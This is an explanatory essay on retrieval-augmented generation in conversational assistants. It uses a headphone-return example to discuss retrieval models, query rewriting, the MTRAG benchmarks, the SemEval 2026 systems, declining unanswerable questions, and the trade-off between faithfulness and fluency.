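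Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave RAG its name in 2020. Their retriever (the component that searches) gave each passage z a weight, p(z | X, C), and the weights of the retrieved passages added up to 1. As before, X is the latest message and C is the conversation history. Their generator used the weights in one of two ways. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole reply from each passage separately, then takes the weighted average:

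P(Y | X, C) = Σ_z p(z | X, C) × Π_t P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z, X, C)

RAG-Token takes the weighted average at every token:

P(Y | X, C) = Π_t Σ_z p(z | X, C) × P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z, X, C)

Suppose the search for "What if I've opened them?" returns the 14-day rule with a weight of 0.6 and the 30-day rule for unopened headphones with a weight of 0.4. When RAG-Token reaches the number, the probabilities might look like this:

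| Next token | From the 14-day passage | From the 30-day passage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58 |
| "30" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37 |

The right number is more probable, but a system that samples would still write "30" more than a third of the time. If the two weights were swapped, "30" would be more probable, by 0.53 to 0.42, so a small mistake in weighting the passages can change the answer.

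Because RAG-Token mixes the passages again at each token, a reply can take one fact from one passage and the next from another. This helps when the answer is spread over several passages. In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway and drew on a different passage for each of two book titles.

Mixing can also join facts that don't belong together. Suppose opened headphones earn store credit and unopened ones a full refund. After "14 days for a", the model gives "credit" a probability of 0.9 and "refund" 0.1 when it reads the 14-day passage, and the reverse when it reads the 30-day passage. RAG-Token gives the false combination of 14 days and a refund a probability of 0.58 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.24. RAG-Sequence gives it 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because it scores the whole answer under one passage at a time and neither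 passage makes both halves likely.

In Fusion-in-Decoder, which Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave proposed at about the same time, an encoder reads each passage separately, together with the question, and turns it into vectors. The decoder, which writes the reply, then reads the vectors of all the passages at once, so there is no weighted average. Encoding the passages separately takes less computation because the encoder compares every token with every other token in its input. Ten passages of 500 tokens need 10 × 500² = 2.5 million comparisons when encoded separately, but 5,000² = 25 million as one long text. The decoder can draw on both return rules as it writes, though it can still wrongly combine half of one with half of the other. When Shuster and colleagues used such designs for conversation in 2021, human raters found fewer hallucinations than without retrieval.

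### How current assistants differ

Most current assistants place the passages in the prompt (the model's input text), next to the instructions and the conversation. The model processes all of this text together, so it can distinguish the rule for opened headphones from the rule for unopened ones. However, nothing in this design forces "14 days" and "store credit" to come from the same passage.

The model often controls the search as well. It writes a query, reads the results and can search again before it replies. For example, if the first search finds only the rule for unopened headphones, the model can search specifically for "opened".

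Extra rounds of checking take time, and their benefits vary. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared complete RAG pipelines on single questions. Two pipelines with three rounds of checking scored 0.91 and 0.92 for faithfulness and took 12 to 14 seconds per question. One that answered directly scored 0.74 and took 5 seconds. The pipelines used different prompts, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole gain.

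Checking can even remove good evidence. In one case from the same study, an automatic quality check led the system to discard 14 of its 15 passages.

Handa and Azad tested a method in which the model plans its own sub-questions and guides the search. Its F1, the word-overlap score, fell by only about 2 points when a question was split over several turns, less than half the average drop for the other retrieval methods. But its answers had the second-lowest F1 of any retrieval method in the study, so the small drop doesn't make it a good choice.

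### Deciding whether to search

The system first determines from the conversation whether to search or reply directly. For example, it should search before answering "What if I've opened them?" but can reply to "Thanks!" without searching.

The model may skip a necessary search because it already seems to have an answer. It may have learned in training that shops usually allow 30 days, or its prompt may still contain the passage about unopened headphones from the previous turn. That passage looks relevant because it covers headphone returns at this shop, but it gives the wrong rule. An unnecessary search is less serious, although it takes time and can add distracting text.

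There is little evidence on how often systems make the wrong decision about whether to search. Handa and Azad's simulations search at every turn. The experiments by Katsis and colleagues on MTRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation in conversation, leave out the ten purely conversational messages, such as greetings and thanks.

### Rewriting the follow-up

The rewriting step uses the conversation history to turn the latest message into a question that makes sense on its own. For example, "What if I've opened them?" might become "How long do I have to return headphones after opening them?"

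If a rewrite drops the word "opened", the search will probably return the wrong rule. Adding too much can also cause errors. If the system has just told the customer "Yes, within 30 days", the rewrite might become "Can I return opened headphones within 30 days?" The "30" then makes the search favour the rule for unopened headphones.

MTRAG tests how well retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems handle follow-ups. It contains 110 human-made conversations about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government information and cloud software. Annotators wrote the questions while talking to a live RAG assistant, corrected the passages it found, and edited its replies on 92% of turns. Each of the 842 tasks consists of a user message and the conversation before it.

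*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) followed MTRAG with 666 harder tasks and added banking and telecommunications. About 18% of the later questions in MTRAG that have an answer in the documents depend on earlier turns, compared with about 46% of all such questions in MTRAG-UN.

Both studies measured recall, which here means the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five results:

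| Retriever | MTRAG, last message | MTRAG, rewritten | MTRAG-UN, last message | MTRAG-UN, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 20% | 25% | 29% | 36% |
| BGE-base 1.5 (vectors) | 30% | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Elser (learned word weights) | 49% | 52% | 40% | 49% |

Rewriting the query helped every retriever. Sending the whole conversation as the query worked worse than sending only the last message, often because it kept bringing back the same passages. In MTRAG-UN, rewriting raised Elser's recall from 39% to 52% for questions that depended on earlier turns, and from 40% to 46% for questions that made sense on their own.

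The gap between first and later turns in MTRAG is much larger. With rewriting, Elser retrieved 89% of the relevant passages on first turns but 47% on later ones. Pronouns like "them" explain little of the gap, because Elser retrieved only 48% even for later questions that made sense on their own. The first questions were probably easier, because annotators took them from existing question sets or wrote them about a chosen document, then had to vary the passages as the conversation continued.

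A later result is consistent with this explanation. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear decline in retrieval as conversations grew longer, although reply quality did decline. SemEval is a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and its 2026 Task 8 used new conversations of the MTRAG type.

The winning retrieval system in that competition searched with five rewrites instead of one. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, had a language model write these versions:

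- a minimal rewrite that fills in what the message leaves out
- a version in the vocabulary of the documents
- a made-up passage that answers the question
- a version expanded by step-by-step reasoning
- a list of names and keywords

The made-up passage is useful because an answer often resembles the real passage more than a question does. It seems risky in the headphones example, though, because if the model invents "Opened headphones may be returned within 30 days", the invented number could again favor the wrong rule.

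To combine the five result lists, Athanasiou and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage d by its position in each list s:

score(d) = Σ_s w_s / (k + rank_s(d))

Here w_s is the weight of a list and k controls how quickly the score falls with rank. Suppose two lists each have a weight of 1 and k is 60. If the 14-day rule is second in one list and third in the other, it scores 1/62 + 1/63 ≈ 0.0320. If the 30-day rule is first in one and tenth in the other, it scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. The 14-day rule ranks higher because both searches placed it near the top, though neither placed it first.

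On the original MTRAG conversations, recall in the top five rose from 48.3% without rewriting to 52.7% with the minimal rewrite and 60.7% with all five. This suggests that wording affects retrieval even after the missing context has been restored to the question.

Handa and Azad found the same sensitivity by working in the opposite direction, from complete questions to fragments. They broke questions into pieces, as Laban and colleagues had done, and gave systems all the pieces as a list in one message. The list contained the same information as the original question, but BM25's recall fell from 45.6% to 18.6%, and the resulting answers lost 11.7 points of F1. Three methods that first had a language model pick out the names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points.

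Repeating the earlier pieces during the conversation fully restored the performance of these three methods, but only partly helped the others. The study included no rewriting step, so its losses are a better guide to simple systems that search with the customer's own words than to systems like Athanasiou's.

### Retrieving and reranking passages

The search takes the rewritten question and returns a ranked list of passages, and the model might read the top five. The system has to cut the documents into these passages beforehand. MTRAG's passages are 512 tokens long and overlap, so that a sentence near a cut can appear whole in at least one of them.

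Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate the heading "Opened items" from the line "Headphones: 14 days", and then neither passage answers the question. Levy and colleagues found that the choice of splitting method alone could make a relative difference of 36% in retrieval scores.

Retrieval studies often report nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which also takes the order of the results into account:

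DCG = Σ_i rel_i / log₂(i + 1)

Here rel_i is the relevance of the passage at position i. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1. If the 14-day rule is the only relevant passage, nDCG@5 is 1 when it comes first, 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it is outside the top five.

Lupart and colleagues' system, which came second in retrieval, narrows the list in stages:

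1. A search with the rewritten question fetches 1,000 passages.
2. A reranking model scores each passage separately and keeps the best 20.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the conversation, compares the 20 passages with one another and orders the best ten.
4. The generator receives the top five.

GPT-4.1 receives the full conversation because the rewrite may have left something out. The first reranker raised nDCG@5 from 0.484 to 0.548, and GPT-4.1 did not change that score. GPT-4.1 did choose better top passages, raising nDCG@1 from 0.512 to 0.533, but this matters less when the generator reads five passages.

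Near-identical passages are a particular problem. In MTRAG-UN, Elser's recall was 32% for banking and 39% for telecommunications, but averaged 52% in the other domains. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this is partly because different companies have very similar pages about, for example, their checking accounts. A shop's rules for opened and unopened headphones are even more alike.

Some systems try to avoid repetition by moving a passage down the list if it resembles one higher up. In the return rules example, this could push the 14-day rule out of the top five because it looks like the 30-day rule. Levy and colleagues found that such a filter lowered retrieval scores by 3.6% on average. They suggest this happened because overlapping passages often contain the same supporting evidence.

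Adding more components brings diminishing returns. Judging by their separate effects, the three best retrieval improvements in Levy and colleagues' tests should together have raised nDCG@10 by 47%, but the pipeline with all three gained only 17% because the components partly did the same job. Athanasiou and colleagues found that adding other retrievers brought in new relevant passages, but at ranks 37 to 54 on average, and pushed better passages out of the top five.

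The best design also depends on how many documents there are. A simpler pipeline did better with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one did better from 25,000 upward and was 13.7% ahead at 200,000. A shop with a few hundred pages should probably start with the simpler design.

### Writing from the passages

The generator takes the conversation, the passages and its instructions and writes the reply. It can fail even if the right passage is there.

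One cause is distraction by other passages. Katsis and colleagues tested it on 426 tasks that had at most two relevant passages. The models received only the relevant passages, or the relevant passages with enough others to make five, or simply the top five from the search. Language-model judges compared each reply with the annotators' reply, and a separate judge rated faithfulness to the passages:

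| Reply and measure | Relevant passages only | With other passages added | Top five from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, overall quality | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Annotators, overall quality | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Annotators, faithfulness | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

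Extra passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's replies by 0.05 without making them less faithful. One would expect this if the model sometimes used the wrong passage, since an answer of "30 days" is faithful to the rule for unopened headphones even when the question calls for a different rule.

With searched passages, the annotators' faithfulness score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 because the search missed some of the passages that supported their replies. The replies themselves were the same in every column. GPT-4o, at 0.65, therefore seems almost as faithful as the annotators, but only because the measure penalizes correct replies whose evidence is missing.

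These models date from 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best of the newer openly available models on MTRAG-UN, scored 0.76 for quality when given the relevant passages and 0.65 when given passages found by search. MTRAG-UN's questions are harder, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but imperfect retrieval still lowers quality considerably.

Models also find evidence harder to use when it arrives over several turns. Handa and Azad compared conversations with single-message versions of the same questions, using only cases where every supporting passage had been retrieved for both. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower on F1. A model that finds the 14-day rule may therefore still fail to connect it with a purchase date the customer mentioned three messages earlier.

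#### When the passages conflict with the model's memory

A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. If the question is about the shop's own return policy, the model should follow the passage. But if the passage contains a mistake that the model could recognize, following it makes the reply worse.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in fifteen systems. They first found the questions each system could answer correctly without documents. Then they changed one statement in a supporting passage so that it pointed to a wrong answer, such as the video game series Uncharted instead of Tomb Raider, and asked again.

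One set of instructions told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other let it rely on its own knowledge when the two conflicted. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that the false statement replaced on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the statement in the text:

| Group of systems | Documents take priority | Own knowledge may override |
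|---|---|---|
| Seven models available as online services, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

For the first group, telling the model to trust the documents more than doubled the rate. The search-trained models followed false evidence most often, a concern because assistants now do much of their own searching. Comparisons between the groups are rough because each system had a different set of questions it had previously answered correctly. False statements near the end of a passage were the most misleading on average.

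The test deliberately includes only questions where the model's memory was right, so it can't measure how often trusting documents helps overall. In a separate check of two small models on 500 questions, giving documents priority raised harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that correct documents fixed.

For questions about its own policies, the shop should still give its documents priority, because the model has no better source. The shop might choose differently for general questions, such as whether headphones work with a certain phone. Developers can also change how much a model relies on its passages through training or the way it selects tokens.

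#### When the model reads a summary

To save money, some systems shorten the passages before passing them to the generator. A summary might reduce the two return rules to "Headphones can be returned within 30 days", and a reply faithful to that summary would misstate the policy.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested how shortening retrieved passages affects citation precision, using 944 ambiguous factual questions. One summarizer reduced the passages to about 8% of their length. By an automatic measure, citation precision in the resulting answers was 0.86 when checked against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original passages. When the system copied selected sentences instead of summarizing, precision was 0.49 against both, compared with 0.51 when it used the full passages.

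The size of the drop is uncertain because the same model both looked for the original sentences behind each summary and judged whether they supported the answer, and no people checked its judgments. It could also miss support that was spread over several sentences. Even so, a summary doesn't show which sentence each claim came from, so a system that uses one should keep links to the originals.

### Why better retrieval may not make replies more faithful

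Levy and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between retrieval quality and the faithfulness of replies. They measured retrieval in 167 pipeline configurations and faithfulness in 122, then calculated the correlation across the configurations they could match. About 5% combined high faithfulness with poor retrieval, and 6% combined good retrieval with low faithfulness.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a system that finds only the 30-day rule and repeats it is perfectly faithful.

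Lupart and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations. Retrieval quality had a correlation of only 0.08 with faithfulness, but 0.48 and 0.41 with two measures that compared the reply with a human answer. Better retrieval therefore tends to go with better answers, and a team that tracked only faithfulness could miss the benefit.

Noise in the scores may partly explain the near-zero result. When Levy and colleagues had a different model score 220 of the answers, its faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.44 with the original ones, and noisy scores make any real relationship look weaker. Their questions were also all single-turn.

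Retrieval quality and faithfulness seem to depend on different components, so a developer who wants both has to measure both. The model that turns text into vectors had one of the strongest associations with retrieval quality but almost none with faithfulness. Faithfulness depended more on how the system expanded or split the question and on whether it checked the evidence before answering.

### Declining when the evidence is missing

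Sometimes the documents don't contain the answer. If the shop has no rule for headphones that somebody else has opened, the system should say so or pass the question to staff. This last step takes the question and the passages and produces a reply, a refusal or a request for more information. It can fail by answering without evidence or by refusing when the passages contain the evidence.

In the original MTRAG tests, models did much worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Two smaller Llama models did relatively well on the unanswerable ones, but only because they said "I don't know" too often in general. In the later MTRAG-UN tests, the GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V3 declined unanswerable questions fairly reliably, but most of the other models still struggled.

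The SemEval competition scored replies with the harmonic mean of three measures. One compared the reply with the human reply and the passages by word and vector similarity, another used language-model judges to compare it with the human reply, and the third measured faithfulness. The harmonic mean stays low if any one of them is low. Athanasiou and colleagues' scores of 0.63, 0.83 and 0.90, for example, gave

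3 / (1/0.63 + 1/0.83 + 1/0.90) ≈ 0.77

Declining an unanswerable question earned full marks and answering it earned none. Declining an answerable question also earned none.

IBM's official *MTRAGEval* task page lists GPT-4o at 0.60 on the original MTRAG questions when it received the relevant passages and 0.53 when it had to use passages found by search. The annotators' own replies scored 0.89 and 0.81 in the same two settings, so even an excellent system shouldn't be expected to reach 1.

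Good retrieval was not enough to do well in the competition. Athanasiou and colleagues came first of 38 teams in retrieval, with an nDCG@5 of 0.578, and second of 26 in writing from passages supplied by the organizers, with a score of 0.770. When their system had to do both, it scored 0.541 and came 11th of 29. Lupart and colleagues came second in retrieval but 23rd in writing from supplied passages and 20th in the combined task. They blame the low rankings mainly on having no explicit step for unanswerable questions.

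The high scores with supplied passages are partly due to a flaw in the test. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, won that part with 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the strongest baseline. They report that 97 of the 507 questions were unanswerable and that all 97 came without passages. Their system sent "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which earned full marks without any judgment about the evidence. A real search nearly always returns something, such as the 30-day rule, and the system has to recognize that the result doesn't answer the question.

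Bondarenko and colleagues had seven models write replies and GPT-4o-mini choose the one that best fitted the passages. They argue that this method contributed more than the shortcut, but on answerable questions it scored 0.785, barely above the best single model's 0.782.

This shortcut is not available in the combined task, where Athanasiou and colleagues used three language-model judges to decide whether to answer. One judge checked the passages, another checked the sentences extracted from them, and the third checked the draft reply. On the original MTRAG questions, the system caught only 21.8% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly declined 4.2% of the rest. Because answerable questions are far more common, these rates imply that only about 12 of the system's 45 refusals were correct.

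The judges of the passages and sentences often detected insufficient evidence, but the judge of the draft tended to accept anything plausible. It would probably have accepted "Yes, within 30 days." Without that judge, the system caught more unanswerable questions but also rejected many replies that the passages partly supported. Every version tested had this trade-off.

A question can also have several answers because the customer has left something out. For example, "Can I return headphones?" doesn't specify whether they have been opened, which determines the return period. MTRAG-UN includes such underspecified questions, and if there are only two or three possibilities, its reference replies give a short answer for each and ask which one applies. Here that might be "Yes, within 30 days if they're unopened or 14 days if they're opened. Have you opened them?" This reply would have answered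 the customer's follow-up before they asked it.

All the models in that study did poorly on these underspecified questions because they tended to answer just one plausible interpretation. Bondarenko and colleagues' best single model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.34 with only detailed instructions and 0.38 when shown four example conversations. Their full system scored slightly lower, at 0.37, because in the selection step GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification.

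## How much fluency is lost by keeping to the source

Once a system has found the 14-day rule, its reply can follow the policy's wording closely or loosely. Looser wording reads better but leaves more room for error, so it seems a shop must give up some fluency to get reliability. Several studies have tried to measure how much.

### The restriction argument

Aksitov and colleagues began with a simple hypothesis. Requiring a reply to agree with the evidence rules out some of the replies a model could otherwise give, so the best remaining reply may be less fluent. With Ω again standing for all possible replies, let Ω_E be the smaller set that the evidence E supports, and F(Y) a score for how fluent reply Y is in the conversation. Then

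max F(Y) over Ω_E ≤ max F(Y) over Ω

This always holds, because every reply in Ω_E is also in Ω. But the two sides are equal whenever one of the most fluent replies is also supported. If the evidence contains both return rules, "Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30" is supported, and it's hard to think of a more natural answer.

Keeping to the source reduces fluency when the evidence lacks the answer. If the policy doesn't cover headphones that somebody else has opened, "Yes, within 30 days" flows better than "I can't find a rule for that", but only the second is acceptable. The loss also depends on how much of the reply needs support. A strict rule would forbid "Sorry they didn't suit you", since nothing in the policy supports it. Most studies require support only for factual claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), for example, exempted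 questions to the user and statements about the system itself.

The inequality also concerns the best possible reply, which a model may not find, so evidence can make the model's actual replies more fluent even while lowering the best possible score. Suppose the most fluent reply would score 100 and the most fluent supported reply 97. Without the policy, the model tends to say that the period depends on the shop, and its replies average 80. With the policy, it can answer directly, and its replies average 90.

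In experiments by Aksitov and colleagues, adding the right passage made replies both better supported and more sensible when the models saw only the user's last question. When the models also had the conversation history, their replies were already mostly sensible, and the passage mainly made them better supported. The dataset makes this result more likely, because its questions are factual and the passage contains the answer, so a sensible reply is usually a supported one. In casual chat, a sensible reply may have little to do with any document.

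A stricter restriction can also be nearly free. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had models mark their quotations with brackets. In one version, the models wrote the quotations freely. In the other, the system blocked any token inside the brackets that would depart from the source. The table shows averages over four sets of questions. ROUGE-L measures how far a reply shares words, in the same order, with a reference answer:

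| Model | Exact quotations, free | Exact quotations, restricted | ROUGE-L, free | ROUGE-L, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 0.447 | 0.445 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 0.472 | 0.461 |

An older model that could only copy from the source scored 0.238, so copying everything lowered the score substantially, though copying only the quotations exactly did not. But ROUGE-L is a crude guide to fluency, and nobody rated the replies by hand. The restriction doesn't control the text outside the brackets, and an exact quotation can still come from the wrong rule. Its clearest drawback was slower replies, which took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds on long medical passages instead of 1.6 to 2.5.

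### Better systems and harder choices

In their main experiments, Aksitov and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on their 100 conversations. They varied the temperature and the prompt's contents, and scored the replies with their automatic measures of attribution and sensibleness.

They distinguish a global trade-off from a local one. Imagine a chart with attribution on the horizontal axis and sensibleness on the vertical axis. Curved lines, like the contours on a map, join points whose two scores have the same harmonic mean. A better system is on a higher contour, further up and to the right. The global view compares systems by the contour they reach. The local view takes one system under fixed conditions and asks what it must give up on one axis to gain on the other, which usually means moving along a contour. These invented figures show the difference:

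| System | Attribution | Sensibleness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Same model, more evidence and less history | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Larger model | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The second system has traded one quality for the other, while the third has improved on both.

Larger PaLM models did better on both qualities, and so did models run at a temperature of 0 rather than 0.7. Moving up one model size had about the same effect as lowering the temperature. The 8-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 did about as well as the 62-billion model at 0.7, and the 62-billion model at 0 did about as well as the 540-billion model at 0.7. A developer who can't afford a larger model can therefore get some of the benefit by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness.

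The researchers found a clear local trade-off between attribution and sensibleness only when they limited the model's input. They started with the whole conversation and no evidence, then removed the oldest messages one at a time and added sentences of evidence, so that the fraction of the conversation and the fraction of the evidence always added up to about one. At the end, the model had all the evidence but no conversation, not even the user's question. As evidence replaced conversation, attribution rose and sensibleness fell.

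The last step makes the result less surprising, because a model that reads the return policy without the customer's question can hardly produce a sensible reply. The experiment shows that evidence and conversation compete when space is short. It doesn't show that supported replies are naturally less fluent. When the researchers gave the largest model the right passage and didn't limit the input, they mostly found no systematic trade-off between fluency and support across the prompts, including those with two or three passages.

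Their finding that more passages raise attribution and lower fluency also depends on the limit. A search that returns three passages is more likely to include the right one than a search that returns one, but the extra text leaves less room for the conversation. The researchers simulated the searches by averaging results from right and wrong passages. For example, if attribution is 0.70 with the right passage and 0.10 with a wrong one, a search that succeeds 60% of the time would score

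0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.46

Raising the success rate to 80% improves the result to 0.58, but with a fixed amount of space, the model loses part of the conversation in exchange.

PaLM could handle about 2,000 tokens. Five passages of 512 tokens, the size used in the MTRAG benchmark, would have exceeded that limit before the conversation began. Current models accept far longer inputs, so a shop's assistant can usually fit both the shop's policy and the customer's messages. Even when everything fits, extra passages can distract a model, as they did GPT-4o on MTRAG, and lower the quality of its replies.

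The researchers also improved the small model's results by reranking its replies. They generated seven replies to each conversation with seven different prompts, discarded any that the automatic rating classed as not sensible, and kept the one best supported by the evidence. With this reranking, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the 540-billion-parameter model without it. Skipping the sensibleness filter gave slightly better attribution but less sensible replies, so there was still a trade-off between the two, though at a higher level of performance.

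The scores probably overstate how far the small model caught up, because the same automatic measures were used to choose the replies and to grade them. A reply that the entailment model wrongly rated as faithful to the source would be selected and also receive a high score. The small model's results also depended on a large model, which supplied the sensibleness ratings. The researchers suggest training a small model to imitate those ratings.

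### Hiding the evidence or the conversation

*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues) produced a similar effect by deleting words from the input. The researchers trained T5, a small language model, on conversations about Wikipedia topics, then hid varying amounts of either the evidence or the conversation history when the model generated replies. They measured attribution with an entailment model. They measured specificity, or how well a reply fits the particular conversation, by the probability a separate chatbot assigned to the reply.

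Hiding the conversation history from the model raised attribution and lowered specificity, while hiding the evidence did the reverse. A model that can't see "What if I've opened them?" can do little more than repeat the policy, and one that can't see the policy can answer "Oh, that's usually fine!" Developers could therefore raise either score by making the system worse, which is a good reason to distrust any system for which they report only one.

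The automatic scores probably exaggerate the conflict between attribution and specificity. The researchers scaled both scores so that copying the evidence word for word scored 1 for attribution and 0 for specificity, and ignoring the evidence scored the opposite. The human replies in the dataset scored 0.19 for attribution and 0.30 for specificity, while plain T5 scored 0.64 and 0.39. The human replies are unlikely to have been that much worse, and the researchers suspect that the measures don't capture the richer wording people use.

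Human raters saw the same pattern, but it was much weaker. A version of T5 trained to stay closer to the evidence scored higher than plain T5 for attribution (0.907 against 0.880) and lower for specificity (0.718 against 0.761). With 100 conversations and a standard error of about 0.02 on each score, the gain in attribution could be chance, and the evidence for a loss in specificity is only slightly stronger.

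### Citations and usefulness in search engines

The first large study of commercial systems seemed to find a very strong trade-off. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. Thirty-four annotators rated the answers' fluency and perceived utility, or how helpful they seemed, from 1 to 5. They also checked citation recall, the share of sentences that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence:

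| Search engine | Fluency | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations were accurate. Citation accuracy and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96, so the engines whose answers seemed most helpful tended to cite least accurately.

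That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on four engines whose perceived utility scores span only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The correlation between utility and recall, calculated from the same table, is only about −0.53. Perplexity also beat NeevaAI on all four measures, so a gain in one quality doesn't always require a loss in another. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the questions, so the comparison isn't quite even.

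Liu and colleagues think copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to their sources, and copied text is nearly always supported but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. Part of the apparent loss from keeping to the source therefore came from using the wrong source.

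### Five ways to use the same source

To separate wording from the choice of source, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, gave several kinds of reply the same evidence. They define five operating points, which might look like this for the headphones:

| Operating point | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Show pieces of the source | "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days. Unopened headphones may be returned within 30 days." |
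| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words | The policy says that "opened headphones may be returned within 14 days". |
| Paraphrased | Reword, but keep all the information | You can send headphones back for up to 14 days if opened and 30 if not. |
| Entailed | Drop details and draw conclusions | Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30. |
| Abstractive | Add claims without a source | Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30, and you'll need the box. |

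GPT-4 wrote the quoted replies from source snippets, then rewrote them to produce the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive ones. The study added two more systems. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool then searched for citations. The other was Google's Gemini app as of August and September 2024. The 480 questions were of four kinds: ordinary web searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that combine several facts, and medical questions.

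Replies became more fluent and seemed more useful as their wording moved away from the source. Perceived utility was about 200% higher for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards than for extractive output, but the share of properly cited sentences was less than half as large, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The 200% figure is hard to interpret because the ratings ran from 1 to 3, so even a rise from the lowest rating to the highest would be 200%. The researchers presumably rescaled the ratings.

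The headline figures compare the two ends of the range, and most of the loss comes near the abstractive end. The support figures here are calculated from the study's counts of failures, except for Gemini's, which is the reported average:

| System | Sentences fully supported | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 38 |
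| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 43% | 34 |
| Gemini (2024) | 15% | 48 |

Moving from quoted to entailed replies lowered support by about 5 percentage points, made the replies much shorter, and removed almost all the awkwardness. Of the quoted replies that scored below the top mark for fluency, 98.5% had an entailed version that received it. The equivalent figure for perceived utility was 89.6%.

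Gemini was about as fluent and useful as the entailed replies, but its citation coverage was over 80% lower, so it was not trading reliability for fluency. The 85% of its sentences that failed were not necessarily false, since most of them had no citation. Gemini also never gave more than one citation per sentence, perhaps to keep the app fast and uncluttered. The entailed design would be hard to use in a commercial product because it began with ten attempts at each quoted reply, which made it slow and expensive.

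How much a reply gains from rewording depends on the type of question. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted reply gave four accurate quotations about the films and directors but left out the answer, "No", which the entailed reply included. Just over half of the quoted replies to such questions that received less than the top mark for usefulness had this fault. For the third-grader questions, the usual complaint was unsuitable language such as "bicameral" and "synodical", and for the medical ones it was length.

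Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotations for lawyers searching case documents, and paraphrased or entailed replies for explaining medical records to patients. They suggest that a general assistant choose between the styles depending on the question. The shop could do the same, giving an entailed answer to "What if I've opened them?" and an exact quotation if the customer disputes that answer.

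### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

Support falls only slightly from quoted to entailed replies, but the kind of failure changes. In quoted replies, the sentences that failed usually had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed replies, they usually had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader can discover only by opening the source. From Worledge and colleagues' counts, this less visible failure affected about 2.5% of quoted sentences and 10% of entailed ones. Even paraphrasing a quotation made it over 40% slower to check.

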